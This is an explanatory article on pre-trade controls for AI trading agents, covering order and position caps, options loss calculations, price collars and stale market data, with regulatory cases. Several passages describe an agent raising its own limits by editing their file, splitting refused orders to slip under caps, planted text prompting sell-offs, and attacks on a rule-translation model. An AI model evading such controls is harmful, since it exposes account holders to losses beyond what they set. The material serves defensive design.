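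In Prediction Arena, the agents could not call the exchange directly. They could use only approved tools, and the surrounding software carried out their trades. When a customer connects an AI application directly to a broker's MCP server, however, the application itself receives permission to trade. To add a gate, the customer can connect the application to an MCP server that the gate runs, and let only the gate log in to the broker. The customer must also close other routes to the account, such as a browser that the agent controls and that is already logged in. If the broker hosts the agent, the customer usually cannot add a gate and has to rely on whatever limits the broker offers.

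The limits need similar protection. Many agents can write files and run commands, as those in Zhao and colleagues' experiment could within their virtual environment. If an agent can edit the file that contains its limits, it can raise them. The gate should run on a separate machine, or at least under a separate user account, and read its limits from somewhere the agent cannot write to.

People can also switch off controls that sit outside the model. Hygentra's trading software was supposed to close positions automatically when they reached a set loss or profit, but according to Naja and colleagues, a configuration flag disabled this from 13 to 25 August 2026. A sensible precaution is to apply tighter limits immediately and looser ones only after a delay, with a notice to the account's owner.

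### Hard blocks and soft blocks

ESMA does not consider a limit a hard block if the trader or the trading desk can override it, even if it stops the order for a while. The trader must not be able to get round a hard block by changing its settings or splitting the order into smaller ones, even with a colleague's consent. To raise the limit, the firm has to review the settings thoroughly and involve its risk and compliance staff.

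When an agent trades, the model takes the trader's place. A $5,000 cap on single orders fails the test if the model can edit the cap or get around it by sending four $4,000 orders. Many limits that builders would call hard blocks probably fail because the model can split its orders this way.

ESMA strongly recommends adding soft blocks at lower thresholds. It suggests that overriding one should take some effort, such as re-entering the order's details. This gives a person time to notice a mistake, but a model can re-enter the details instantly and may well repeat the error. ESMA also recommends that repeated soft blocks alert the staff who monitor trading. This works just as well for agents, since repeated blocks may mean that the model has misinterpreted something.

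### Citigroup's $444 billion basket

People override soft blocks too. On 2 May 2022 a trader at Citigroup's London securities firm wanted to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of units instead of the field for the dollar value, which created a basket worth $444 billion, more than 7,000 times the intended amount.

According to the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which fined the firm in 2024, the order system displayed a pop-up with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The system allowed the trader to dismiss them all without reading them, which the trader did. Hard blocks elsewhere in the firm's systems then stopped $255 billion of the basket. The remaining $189 billion went to an algorithm that was to sell it in pieces over the day. By the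 time the trader cancelled the order, the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares on European exchanges.

The sales coincided with a sudden fall in some European share indices. ESMA later reviewed firms' pre-trade controls across the EU in response to that year's flash crash in the Nordic markets. The FCA fined the firm £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million. The FCA found that the firm had no hard block that would have rejected the whole basket, and that its real-time monitoring escalated alerts too slowly.

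The trader made the same kind of mistake as an agent that buys 2,000 shares instead of $2,000 worth. Citigroup's systems detected a problem but let the trader decide whether to proceed. The hard blocks that worked checked parts of the basket rather than the whole, so they still let through an amount that no trader could have meant to sell. A hard block on the basket's total value, even one set at $10 billion, would have stopped the entire order.

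### Why each layer needs its own limits

The user's gate, the broker and the exchange have different information about an order. Only the user's gate can check it against the $2,000 the user wanted to spend. But that gate may not receive orders the user places by phone or through a second agent, whereas the broker has a record of everything in the account. The exchange receives orders from all its members and can detect when an order is large enough to disturb the market, but it usually has no information about the customer behind it.

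Each layer can also catch errors that another misses, unless both have the same fault. If the gate and the broker's customer limits take their settings from the same file, one typing error can disable both. If both use the same faulty price, both will miscalculate the order's value. A user who can set limits at the broker should enter them separately and, where possible, in different units, such as dollars at the gate and shares at the broker.

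Making the outer limits looser than the inner ones also helps. Suppose the gate refuses orders above $5,000 and the user has set a limit of $10,000 at the broker. In normal use, the broker's limit should never reject an order. If it does, an order has bypassed the gate or the gate has failed, and the user should stop the agent and find out why. If both limits were the same, a rejection by the broker might only reflect a small difference in how the two systems value an order.

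### Proving that an order obeys the rules

Ordinary code can still contain errors, so some researchers want a mathematical proof that an order obeys the rules. Rashie proposes a gate based on Lean 4, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

Before any trading begins, a compliance officer writes a rule in English, for example that no trade may exceed 10% of the firm's available daily capital. Aristotle, an AI system made by Harmonic, translates the rule into Lean, and Lean checks that the result is well formed. For an order with quantity *q* and price *p*, and available capital *C*, the rule might become *q* × *p* ≤ 0.10 × *C*.

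When the agent proposes a trade, the software fills in the numbers and uses Lean to check whether the statement is true. Suppose the firm has $1 million available. An order for 1,900 shares at $50.10 produces the statement 95,190 ≤ 100,000, which Lean can prove, so the order goes through. An order for 2,000 shares produces 100,200 ≤ 100,000, which is false, so the gate blocks it. The gate also blocks an order if Lean can neither prove nor disprove the statement. Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. Rashie cites an average of 5 microseconds per check, though that figure comes from Amazon's access-control language Cedar, not from a trading system.

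Every order that passes is guaranteed to satisfy the formal rule, given the numbers the software supplied. If the capital figure is out of date, Lean will correctly prove a statement about the wrong number. The formal rule may also differ from what the compliance officer meant. The formula above applies to each trade separately, so ten trades of 9% each would all pass and use 90% of the capital. If the officer meant a daily total, the translation is wrong, but Lean cannot detect this because the formula is valid.

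Rashie identifies the translation as the main vulnerability. An attacker who can influence Aristotle's input might get it to map a forbidden action to a permitted symbol, and Lean would then approve the action. Rashie's proposed defences include a fixed table that links financial terms to Lean symbols, a trial period in which people compare the system's decisions with their own and measure how often the translation fails, and a sandbox to contain a successful attack. The sandbox may protect the firm's computers, but it would not stop a bad order, because the gate sends approved orders to the market.

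Even without an attacker, a language model may translate the same policy differently on different runs. This is less serious if the model translates the policy once, in advance, as Rashie intends, because people can then inspect the formal rule and test it on orders whose correct result they already know, including a series of 9% trades. It would be much more serious if the model translated the policy again for each order.

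For a single cap, an ordinary comparison gives the same answer as a proof and is easier to read. Formal verification is more useful when many rules interact. Amazon has used Lean to prove that in Cedar a rule forbidding an action always overrides one permitting it, whatever order the system evaluates them in. A builder could try to prove that no sequence of approved orders can take a position above its cap, even if every order fills. As long as the broker's data was correct, the proof would cover every possible sequence, including those that tests miss. An engineer could write the property to be proved by hand, without a language model to translate it.

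## Capping order size, position and possible loss

An agent can comply with a $5,000 cap on single orders and still buy $5,000 of the same stock every minute. The gate also needs caps on what the account holds, how much it trades in a day and how much it could lose. For shares, checking these caps is mostly a matter of adding up quantities correctly. Options need a different calculation, because the account could lose $400 or $9,900 on one contract, depending on whether the order pairs it with a second.

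### Caps on a single order

A maximum order quantity rejects any order for more than a set number of shares or contracts. A maximum notional value rejects any order for which *q* × *p* × *m* exceeds a set amount, where *q* is the quantity, *p* the price and *m* the contract multiplier (1 for shares). A gate should have both, because the notional cap accounts for the difference between a $5 share and a $500 one, and the quantity cap doesn't use a price, so it still works when the price data is wrong.

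Neither cap accounts for how heavily a stock trades. An order for 10,000 shares is trivial in a large company but could equal a whole day's volume in a small one. NYSE lets its members cap an order at a percentage of the stock's average daily volume, although this control is optional, like nearly all the others NYSE offers.

FIA recommends separate size limits for futures, options and spreads on the same underlying asset. It also recommends repeating the check whenever an order changes. Otherwise an agent could get an order for 100 shares approved and then amend it to 10,000.

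Whether an order passes the notional cap depends on which price the gate uses to value it. The gate can safely value a limit buy order at its limit price, because the account cannot pay more than that. A market buy order has no maximum price, so the gate should value it at the current asking price plus a margin, or convert it to a limit order. The gate should value a sell order at its limit price or the market price, whichever is higher, because the order can fill well above its limit. For example, an order to sell 1,000 shares at a limit of $1 appears to be worth $1,000, but if the stock trades at $50, the account will sell about $50,000 of it.

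Some mistaken orders pass caps on both quantity and value. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the release that adopted the Market Access Rule, gives the example of a trader who means to buy 2,000 shares at $2.00 but enters 2 shares at $2,000.00. Both orders are worth $4,000 and the mistaken one is for fewer shares, but a price collar would stop it.

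The caps should not rise with the model's confidence. Wang and colleagues replayed 58 bets from their prediction-market agent under two staking rules, keeping the forecasts and the $580 total stake the same. Equal stakes lost 10.7%. Stakes proportional to the gap between the model's probability and the market price lost 55.5%, because the larger stakes went to forecasts that were confidently wrong. The sample is small, so a few bad bets may explain much of the difference.

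The agent uses a more cautious formula, a quarter of the Kelly stake (the bet that maximises long-run growth if the probabilities are right). If a contract costs *c* dollars and pays $1 if the event happens, and the model estimates the event's probability as *f*, the agent stakes ¼ × (*f* − *c*) / (1 − *c*) of the account. At a price of $0.50 and an estimated probability of 90%, the stake is 20% of the account. The stake is still 20% if the model estimates 90% but the true probability is 50%, so Wang and colleagues also cap each trade in code.

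### Caps on the whole account

Let *P* be the account's position in an instrument, and let *B* and *S* be the unfilled quantities of its working buy and sell orders, counting the proposed order as working. The highest position the account could reach is *P* + *B*, if every buy filled and no sell did. The lowest is *P* − *S*. The caps below use these two numbers.

| Cap | What the gate limits | What the cap is for |
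|---|---|---|
| Maximum position | The highest and lowest possible position in one instrument | Stopping small orders from adding up to a large holding |
| Gross exposure | The total size of all positions, counting long and short positions both as positive | Limiting the account's overall size |
| Net exposure | Long positions minus short positions | Limiting a bet on the whole market rising or falling |
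| Concentration | Exposure to a group of related instruments | Limiting the damage from one event |
| Daily traded value | The value of everything bought and sold today, plus working orders | Limiting repeated buying and selling |

With *i* standing for each instrument, gross exposure at its worst is:

Σ *pᵢ* × *mᵢ* × max(|*Pᵢ* + *Bᵢ*|, |*Pᵢ* − *Sᵢ*|)

For a net cap of *N*, the gate checks both directions:

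Σ *pᵢ* × *mᵢ* × (*Pᵢ* + *Bᵢ*) ≤ *N* and Σ *pᵢ* × *mᵢ* × (*Pᵢ* − *Sᵢ*) ≥ −*N*

A cap on net exposure alone can allow very large long and short positions. On 1 August 2012, a software fault caused Knight Capital, a large US broker, to build up unwanted long positions of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and short positions of about $3.15 billion in 74 others, according to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Gross exposure was $6.65 billion, but net exposure was $350 million. Knight lost more than $460 million.

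Concentration caps are necessary because instruments with different names can carry the same risk. If an agent may put 15% of the account into any one stock, it can put 60% into four chip makers that tend to fall together. Wang and colleagues' agent caps the total staked on correlated contracts about the same event. Someone has to decide how to group the instruments, and the gate should read those groups from its own settings, since a model might group them differently when proposing a trade.

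The daily cap covers a case that the exposure caps miss. Suppose an agent buys $5,000 of a stock, sells it, and does this 100 times. Its position never exceeds $5,000, but it has traded $1 million. If each trade costs 0.1% of its value, the account has lost $1,000 even if the price never moves.

### Why a position cap must count working orders

With a position cap of *L*, a buy order for quantity *q* passes only if:

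*P* + *B* + *q* ≤ *L*

A sell order passes only if:

*P* − *S* − *q* ≥ −*L*

Suppose the position cap is 1,000 shares, the account holds 600 and has working buy orders for 300, and the agent proposes to buy 200 more. The check should include the working orders, so it computes 600 + 300 + 200 = 1,100 and rejects the new order. A check that left them out would compute 600 + 200 = 800 and wrongly pass it.

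The buy formula leaves out *S* because working sell orders may never fill. If the account also had an order to sell 300 shares at a price well above the market, subtracting those shares would allow purchases that the sale might never offset.

An account that must not go short needs a position floor of zero instead of −*L*. An agent could breach that floor by placing two sell orders for the same shares, one to take a profit if the price rises and another to limit the loss if it falls. If the account holds 600 shares and each order is for 600, filling both would take the position to −600. If the broker links the orders so that a fill on one cancels the other, the gate can count them once, although both may occasionally fill in a fast market.

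When 100 of the 300 working shares fill, *P* rises to 700 and *B* falls to 200, so their sum stays at 900. A cancellation reduces the sum, but the gate should lower it only after the broker confirms the cancellation, because the order can still fill while the request is on its way. If the agent asks to reduce a working order from 300 shares to 100, the gate should likewise count 300 until the broker confirms the change.

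Some firms wanted the Market Access Rule to count only executed trades. The SEC refused, because fast systems can build up exposure before executions reach the controls. But it did let brokers discount working orders based on a model of how likely they are to fill, provided the brokers keep checking the model's accuracy. This suits a market maker that expects to cancel most of its orders, but it is a poor fit for an agent with a few working orders, because they may well fill together. If the agent has buy orders at $49, $48 and $47, a sharp fall in price fills all three and leaves the account holding the full position as it loses value.

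Knight had position limits for some of its trading groups, but these did not count outstanding orders. It also set a $2 million gross limit on the account where the unwanted positions first appeared. Knight had not connected this limit to order entry, so the system kept trading after the account exceeded it. Knight's main monitoring tool depended on staff watching a screen that did not display the limits.

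A limit that acts only after a trade can still be useful as a second layer. Cboe's *Risk Controls Summary* describes both pre-order and post-execution limits at its futures exchange. A pre-order limit rejects the offending order but lets the firm send others. If a trade breaches a post-execution limit, the exchange cancels the firm's open orders in that product and rejects new ones until someone resets the control. The position may already be over the limit by then, but the agent can't keep trading that product by sending smaller orders.

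### When two agents submit at once

The formula can still fail if the gate checks two orders before recording either. Suppose the account again holds 600 shares with working buys for 300, and agents A and B each propose to buy 100. Both checks compute 1,000 and pass, but the account could now reach 1,100 shares. A single agent can cause the same problem, since many models can request several tool calls at once.

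The gate prevents this by reserving capacity. In one indivisible step it reads the totals, checks the order and records the quantity as reserved, and no other order can be checked until it finishes. A database transaction or a software lock can do this. If *R* is the quantity that the gate has reserved but that does not yet appear in the broker's data, the buy check becomes:

*P* + *B* + *R* + *q* ≤ *L*

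Agent A's order now raises *R* to 100. When the gate checks agent B's order, it computes 600 + 300 + 100 + 100 = 1,100 and rejects the order.

The gate can release the lock before it contacts the broker, because the reservation protects the capacity. When the broker's data shows the working order, the gate moves the quantity from *R* to *B* in another single step, so that it doesn't count the shares twice or omit them. If the broker rejects the order, the gate cancels the reservation. If the outcome is unknown, as with NinjaTrader's "failed" status, the gate must keep the reservation until it has confirmed the outcome.

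The gate must save the reservation to disk before sending the order, or a crash before the save will erase the reservation while the order is live. It must also reserve against every cap in one all-or-nothing step. Otherwise, an order that passes the position cap but fails the gross cap can leave a reservation in place even though the order was never sent.

If the agents use separate gates that cannot share a record, the builder can divide the cap between them. The SEC accepts this approach for brokers that send a customer's orders to several exchanges. A broker with a $1,000,000 limit for a customer can set $200,000 at each of five exchanges, but it cannot use spare capacity at one exchange to raise the limit at another. Two agents with a joint cap of 1,000 shares would get 500 each. Dividing the cap wastes capacity when one agent is idle, but it needs no coordination and stops a faulty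 agent from using up the other's allowance.

### Parent orders and their children

Suppose an agent orders 50,000 shares when the user wanted 5,000, and execution software splits the order into 500 child orders of 100 shares each. Every child order passes a 1,000-share cap. ESMA therefore considers limits on child orders alone insufficient. It expects firms to limit the size of both the parent order and each child order, and to check the running total of the child orders against the parent order.

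Each of these checks catches a different fault. A cap on the parent rejects the order for 50,000 shares. A cap on each child catches a slicing error that puts the whole order into one slice. The running total catches software that does not stop when the parent is complete. For a parent of quantity *T*, a new child of quantity *q* passes only if:

shares already filled + shares in working children + *q* ≤ *T*

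Knight's loss came from a failure in the running total of executed shares. Its order router had once counted the shares executed for each parent order and stopped sending child orders when the parent was full. In 2005 Knight moved this count to another part of the code and did not retest a disused function that depended on it. A faulty software update in 2012 brought that function back into use on one server. The router then sent millions of child orders for 212 small customer orders in about 45 minutes, which produced 4 million executions covering more than 397 million shares. Another part of Knight's system had recorded that the parent orders were full, but it did not send this information to the router.

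When calculating exposure, the gate should count the parent's unfilled quantity once and leave out its children, because they are the same shares.

When an agent splits a refused order into smaller ones, it declares no parent order, so nothing in the messages connects them. The gate can create one from the user's instruction. If the user asks for up to $2,000 of Ford, the gate sets a $2,000 budget for buying Ford, and every later order to buy Ford counts against it, whatever the stated reason. For agents that trade without specific instructions, the gate can add up all orders in the same instrument and direction over a set period.

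### Orders that reduce risk

A badly written cap can stop an account from reducing its position. Suppose the check compares |*P*| + *q* with the cap for every order. An account that holds 1,000 shares, exactly at its cap, could not sell 200 of them, because the check would compute 1,200. With the sell formula above, the check computes 1,000 − 200 = 800 and allows the sale.

A subtler version tests whether the resulting position is within the cap. This fails when the account is already over the cap, perhaps because the user has just lowered it from 1,500 shares to 1,000. If the account holds 1,200 shares and the agent tries to sell 100, the gate rejects the sale because the resulting 1,100 is still too high, even though the sale would reduce the excess. The separate buy and sell formulas avoid this because a sale only has to keep the position above the lower bound.

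Gross and daily caps need an explicit exception for orders that reduce risk. An agent that has used up its daily traded value by noon should still be able to sell what it bought that morning. For a long position in shares, the gate can treat a sale as reducing risk if *q* ≤ *P* − *S*, where *q* is the size of the new order, *P* is the number of shares held and *S* is the number in working sell orders. The account then cannot go short even if every working sell order fills. With 600 shares held and working sells for 500, a new order to sell 200 fails this test because the account could end up 100 shares short.

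The exception should cover only the caps that measure exposure or daily volume. The price collar and the maximum order size should still apply, because a sale can be a mistake, and planted text can cause an agent to sell everything at a terrible price. With a size cap of 500 shares, an agent can still close a position of 1,000 in two orders.

However, selling shares or an option the account owns can increase risk if that holding limits the loss on another position.

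### Why size caps fail for options

A call is an option to buy 100 shares at the strike price, and a put is an option to sell them. The buyer pays a premium, which is the most the buyer can lose. The seller, also called the writer, keeps the premium but must trade at the strike price if the buyer exercises the option. Sellers therefore usually make a small gain but occasionally take a large loss.

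Suppose a stock trades at $105 and an agent expects it to stay above $100. The agent sells a put with a $100 strike and buys another with a $95 strike and the same expiry. This combination is a spread, and each option is a leg. After paying for the 95 put, the account receives $1.00 a share, or $100 per spread. The table shows the result at expiry, ignoring fees.

| Stock price at expiry | Sold 100 put | Bought 95 put | Premium | Result of the spread | Result without the 95 put |
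|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $110 | $0 | $0 | +$100 | +$100 | +$100 |
| $97 | −$300 | $0 | +$100 | −$200 | −$200 |
| $95 | −$500 | $0 | +$100 | −$400 | −$400 |
| $50 | −$5,000 | +$4,500 | +$100 | −$400 | −$4,900 |
| $0 | −$10,000 | +$9,500 | +$100 | −$400 | −$9,900 |

Below $95, the bought put gains a dollar for each further dollar lost on the sold put, so the total loss cannot exceed ($5 − $1) × 100 = $400. Without the bought put, it can reach ($100 − $1) × 100 = $9,900. In their example, Wang and Saxena keep the premium at $1.00 in both cases. In practice, the account would receive slightly more if it didn't have to pay for the second put, so the maximum loss without that put would be slightly below $9,900.

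A quantity cap counts the sold put as one contract, with or without the bought put. A notional cap based on the premium gives 1 × 100 × $1.00 = $100 in both cases, so a $5,000 cap would allow 50 contracts. Those could lose $20,000 as spreads and $495,000 without the bought puts.

The gate could instead multiply the strike by the number of shares, which FINRA's *2360. Options* calls the aggregate exercise price. That gives $10,000 for the sold put. This is close to the true risk if the put stands alone, but 25 times too high if it is part of the spread. For a sold call, this figure is not an upper limit on the loss.

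The broker's margin check may also let an account take on a possible loss much larger than its balance. Under FINRA's margin rule, the basic requirement for a sold put on a stock is the option's market value plus 20% of the value of the shares, minus the amount by which the share price exceeds the strike. With the stock at $105 and the put at $1.00, that is $100 + $2,100 − $500 = $1,700. The possible loss is $9,900, though brokers can require more than the basic amount.

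Exchanges also offer limits based on delta, the amount an option's price changes when the stock moves by $1. According to CME Group's *Pre-Trade Risk Management*, delta puts different instruments on a common scale. For example, a call on 100 shares with a delta of 0.10 behaves like 10 shares. This helps when an exposure cap covers both options and shares, but delta describes only small price moves. If the stock rises far enough, the same call behaves like 100 shares.

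### Computing the maximum loss

The gate can calculate the worst result at expiry exactly. At a stock price of *X*, a call with strike *K* is worth max(0, *X* − *K*) per share and a put is worth max(0, *K* − *X*). Let *nᵢ* be the number of contracts in leg *i*, positive if bought and negative if sold, *vᵢ*(*X*) the leg's value per share, and *C* the total premium received, or minus the premium paid. The result is:

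*C* + 100 × Σ *nᵢ* × *vᵢ*(*X*)

On a graph, this is a series of straight lines that change direction only at the strikes, so the gate does not need to check every price. FINRA's margin rule uses this property for spreads. It calculates the net gain or loss at every strike in the spread and takes the greatest loss.

A builder who copies this method without its conditions can seriously underestimate the possible loss. For example, a put sold by itself with a strike of $100 is worth nothing at that price, which is the only strike, so the method finds no loss. FINRA (2012) restricted the method to combinations with equal amounts bought and sold among the calls and among the puts. It works for these spreads because their losses level off beyond the outermost strikes. All the options must also have the same underlying asset, and the sold ones must expire no later than the bought ones.

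A gate that may receive any order should also calculate the result at a stock price of zero, which finds the $9,900 loss, and check what happens as the price rises without limit. The loss has no maximum if the order sells more calls than it buys and the account does not hold enough free shares to cover the difference.

Suppose an agent sells a call on 100 shares with a strike of $100 for $2.00 a share, and the account holds no shares. If the stock reaches $150, the account must buy 100 shares at $150 and sell them at $100, losing $4,800 after the $200 premium. At $300 it loses $19,800. Because the share price has no upper limit, the gate cannot calculate a maximum loss and should reject the order regardless of the cap.

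### Legs that fill or close separately

Wang and Saxena recommend calculating the maximum loss for the whole order and for each leg separately, because a spread loses its protection if only the sold leg fills. They found that only 4 of the 22 agent systems that can place orders enforce a maximum loss. However, rejecting every order in which a single leg exceeds the cap would be too strict. A $5,000 cap would then block the $400 spread, because the sold put alone could lose $9,900, and would also block every spread that contains a sold call.

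The leg figures are better used to decide how the agent may send the order. If the broker accepts the spread as a single order and fills the legs only together, the gate can apply the cap to the $400. If the agent sends the legs separately, the gate should apply the cap to each leg, given what the account already holds. It would then reject the sold put until the order to buy the 95 put had filled.

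The same problem arises when the agent closes the spread. Selling the 95 put reduces a position the account holds but raises the maximum loss from about $400 to about $9,900. Selling 100 shares that cover a sold call removes the upper limit on the loss entirely. For accounts with options, the gate should therefore recalculate the maximum loss with the proposed order included, and apply the exception for risk-reducing orders only if that loss does not increase.

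Working orders complicate this calculation because any of them might fill. The gate can calculate the maximum loss for every combination of fills and use the largest. Three working orders that each fill completely or not at all give eight combinations, which a computer can check in almost no time. To keep the number of combinations manageable, a builder can limit how many options orders the agent may have open on one stock.

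The $400 maximum also assumes that at expiry both puts are exercised or both expire worthless. If the stock closes at $97, the buyer of the 100 put will normally exercise it, and the account must pay $10,000 for 100 shares. The 95 put expires worthless. The account is down only $200, but it now owns shares it may not be able to afford, and the 95 put no longer limits the loss if they open lower on Monday. A gate can prevent this by requiring the agent to close the whole spread before expiry and alerting the user if it has not.

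## Checking prices and the age of market data

Every dollar cap multiplies a quantity by a price, so a wrong price can let through an order far above the cap. An order of the right size can also trade at a very bad price. The gate therefore has to check the price on each order and confirm that its own market data is correct and recent.

### How a price collar works

A price collar compares an order's limit price with a reference price *R* and allows a deviation of up to a fraction *w* of *R*. A buy order passes if its limit is at most *R* × (1 + *w*), and a sell order passes if its limit is at least *R* × (1 − *w*). If *R* is $50 and *w* is 2%, an agent can bid up to $51 or sell for as little as $49.

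An error in the other direction is usually harmless, since an order to buy a $50 stock at $30 will just remain unfilled. It may still deserve a soft block, because it suggests that the model has misread something.

The collar should cover every type of order. FINRA's *Market Access Rule* criticises brokers for exempting some aggressively priced types, such as limit orders for the closing auction.

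### Choosing the reference price

The reference price can be the last trade, the midpoint between the best bid and the best ask, or the opposite quote, which is the ask for a buy order and the bid for a sell order. The opposite quote is the price at which the order would trade now, so it works well in an active market but badly when the spread between the bid and the ask is wide.

Suppose a thinly traded stock last sold for $20. Before the market opens, the best bid is $12 and the best ask is $21. An agent proposes to sell at $12, and the gate has a 10% collar.

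| Reference | Price | How far $12 is below it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite quote (bid) | $12.00 | 0% | Passes |
| Midpoint | $16.50 | 27% | Rejected |
| Last trade | $20.00 | 40% | Rejected |

A check against the midpoint catches this order but would allow a sale at $15, 25% below the last trade. The last trade is the best reference here, though in such a stock it may be hours or days old.

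Montagnino's *Market Access Control Failures* describes a US broker with a soft block at 5% from the best quotes and a hard block at 10%. Before the open and after the close, spreads in some illiquid stocks became so wide that badly priced orders fell between the bid and the ask and passed both blocks. One traded below the stock's lowest price of the past year.

FINRA's *Market Access Controls* suggests switching to the last sale price when the spread exceeds a set percentage. FINRA also advises having a substitute, such as the previous day's close, in case a price is missing.

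A series of orders can also move the reference price. If ten purchases each push the price up by 1%, they can all pass a 2% collar while the price rises by about 10%. FINRA suggests benchmarking child orders against the price at the time of the first one. A gate can do the same for all the orders an agent places under one instruction.

### Setting the width

A single price collar width does not suit every instrument. Nasdaq penalised a broker whose only price control on single orders was a 20% collar for all securities, according to FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles Nasdaq Charges for Deficiencies in Market Access Controls*. One of its orders, for 50,000 shares, traded up to 5.55% away from the best quotes, well inside the collar.

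The exchanges' rules on cancelling erroneous trades are a useful guide to the maximum width of a price collar. FINRA's rule normally measures a trade's distance from the last sale. Nasdaq Texas's guideline is 3% for stocks above $50 during regular hours. The exchange faulted a broker for using a 5% collar on these stocks, according to FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles Nasdaq Texas Charges for Market-Access Control Failures*. The broker's predecessor had also failed to apply the collar when clients amended their orders.

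A trade 2.5% from the last sale will normally stand, so a customer who wants protection from it needs a narrower collar. In a crisis, exchanges may cancel only trades that are much further from the reference price. Bloomberg Law's *Clearly Erroneous Trades, Circuit Breakers, and Related Developments* recounts that after the "flash crash" of May 2010, they cancelled only trades at least 60% from the reference price, 20,761 in all.

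Percentage collars work poorly for cheap options. If an option has a bid of $0.05 and an ask of $0.10, buying at the ask means paying 33% more than the midpoint. Wang and Saxena recommend basing collars for agents' options orders on the quoted spread. For example, a gate might allow a purchase at up to one cent above the ask.

In a fast market, a collar can be too narrow or its reference price can lag, so it blocks legitimate orders, including sales meant to limit a loss. The user may then want to turn the collar off, which is risky because a burst of rejections can also mean that the orders are wrong.

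Barrentine's *Firm Settles FINRA Charges for Mismanaging Order Algorithms* describes a firm where a software change removed an instruction for the exchange to keep adjusting the prices of certain orders. The firm's collar correctly blocked the orders, but staff thought it was broken and disabled it for three algorithms. The firm then sent 635 orders at prices far from the market. FX News Group's *FINRA fines GTS Securities for failing to prevent entry of erroneous orders* reports that the firm had no written policy on when staff could disable a control.

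### Market orders

Since a market order has no price to compare with the reference, the gate can convert it to a limit order at the edge of the collar. If the ask is $50 and the width is 2%, a market order to buy becomes a limit order at $51. It will usually fill at about $50, but it can't fill at $60 if most sellers disappear. Part of the order may remain unfilled, so the gate should report the change to the agent.

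For large market orders, FINRA suggests comparing the order's size with the stock's average daily volume. This check only helps if the threshold is sensible, and one firm had set its threshold at 500%. At another broker, a coding error in January 2023 let an order to sell 140,000 shares, or 384% of the stock's average daily volume, bypass the check, according to FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles With Nasdaq Over Coding Error That Crashed a Stock*. The price fell from $0.13 to $0.0002 in under a minute, and Nasdaq cancelled 76 trades. The shares were worth $18,200 at $0.13, so even a fairly low dollar cap could have let the order through. A limit price of $0.12 would have prevented nearly all of the fall.

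### Berkshire Hathaway at $185

A collar can also fail because its reference price is wrong. Class A shares in Berkshire Hathaway closed at $627,400 on Friday 31 May 2024. At around 9:50 on Monday morning, about a dozen trades appeared at $185.10 (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). The organisation that runs the combined data feed for stocks listed on the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) was having trouble with its price bands, which are meant to prevent such trades. It said a new software release may have been the cause (The Stack, 2024). NYSE halted trading in the shares.

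According to Interactive Brokers' *IBKR Trading Notice* (2024), some of its customers placed market orders to buy during the halt, presumably expecting to pay about $185. Trading resumed at $648,000, and over the next 98 seconds the price rose as high as $741,971.39, which some customers paid. The exchanges declined to cancel these customers' trades, so Interactive Brokers took over a substantial portion of them and lost about $48 million. Fortune (2024) reported that NYSE did cancel the trades at or below $603,718.30, which included any purchases at $185.10.

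The notice does not mention AI agents, but an agent could easily make the same mistake. If a user told it to invest $2,000, it would calculate that it could buy ten shares. A gate that used the last trade price would value the order at $1,851 and pass it under a $5,000 cap. At the reopening price, ten shares cost $6.48 million. The broker's checks might stop the order, unless they also used the last trade price.

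Comparing the price with Friday's close would have revealed the problem, since the price had apparently fallen by 99.97%. A rule against market orders in halted stocks would also have protected the buyers. So would converting the orders to limit orders, even if the limit was calculated from the wrong price, because an order with a limit of $188.80 (2% above $185.10) could not have filled at $648,000.

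### How data goes out of date

Data can also be correct when it leaves the exchange but out of date by the time the agent or the gate uses it. Each form of stale data needs its own test.

| Stale data | What goes wrong | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Dead feed | The software keeps returning the last price it received | Check that the feed is still sending messages |
| Delayed feed | Prices change normally but arrive late, often by 15 minutes on free services | Compare the exchange's timestamp with the current time |
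| Cached tool result | A tool returns a saved answer instead of making a new request | Use the quote's timestamp, not the reply's |
| Old quote in the model's context | The model reasons from a price it read earlier | Fetch a new price when the order arrives |
| Old position snapshot | The snapshot predates recent fills, so the agent may sell the same shares twice | Refuse a snapshot older than the latest fill report |

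Models are poor at noticing that their information is old. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,864 conversations in which a model had looked something up and the user later asked a follow-up question. The topics ranged from things that change within seconds, such as stock prices, to things that hardly change. Human annotators judged whether the model should look again or answer from what it had. The researchers scored models on how often they agreed with the annotators, with 50% equivalent to guessing. Models scored close to 50% without timestamps, and none exceeded 65% with them. Prompting helped most models only a little, while further training was more promising. Newer models may do better, but a gate should not depend on the model to refresh its own data.

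### Twenty seconds of reasoning

Suppose an agent reads a quote of $50.00, reasons for 20 seconds and proposes to buy at a limit of $50.00. By then the market has fallen to $48.90. A gate that fetches its own price calculates a deviation of (50.00 − 48.90) / 48.90 = 2.2%, so a 2% collar rejects the order. The gate would miss this deviation if it used the agent's quote as the reference.

A small order would probably have filled at about $48.90 a share, less than the agent expected. The bigger concern is that the model has no information about why the price fell. A stock with an annual volatility of 30% typically moves about 0.0124% in one second. Typical moves grow with the square root of time, so the typical move over 20 seconds is about 0.055%. The fall in the example is 40 times that, so news has probably come out, or one of the two prices is wrong.

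*How Much Screening Buys a Second?* (2026) found a similar pattern in trading pools on a blockchain, where the gap between an old quote and the market grew roughly with the quote's age to the power of 0.45, compared with 0.5 for a square root. If *σ* is the typical one-second move and *d* is the largest typical error a builder will accept, the builder can use the square-root relationship to set a maximum age of (*d* / *σ*)² seconds. For the stock above and an error of 0.1%, that is about 65 seconds. If volatility doubles, the maximum falls to about 16 seconds.

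Some agents are too slow for such a limit. *TradingAgents*, a popular open-source system, took a median of more than 240 seconds to decide even in its fastest configuration, according to *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*. In that time the stock would typically move 0.19%. This hardly matters to someone planning to hold the shares for a year, but it could wipe out the profit on a trade meant to earn 0.2%.

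Delayed data can also change how an order executes. *Model-Free Passive Execution via Order-Level Shadowing* (2026) tested a method that sets its prices by following other participants' orders. With information that was 30 seconds old, its cost rose by a factor of 3.9. Orders meant to wait for a better price often traded immediately because the market had already moved past their prices.

### Checking at the decision and at release

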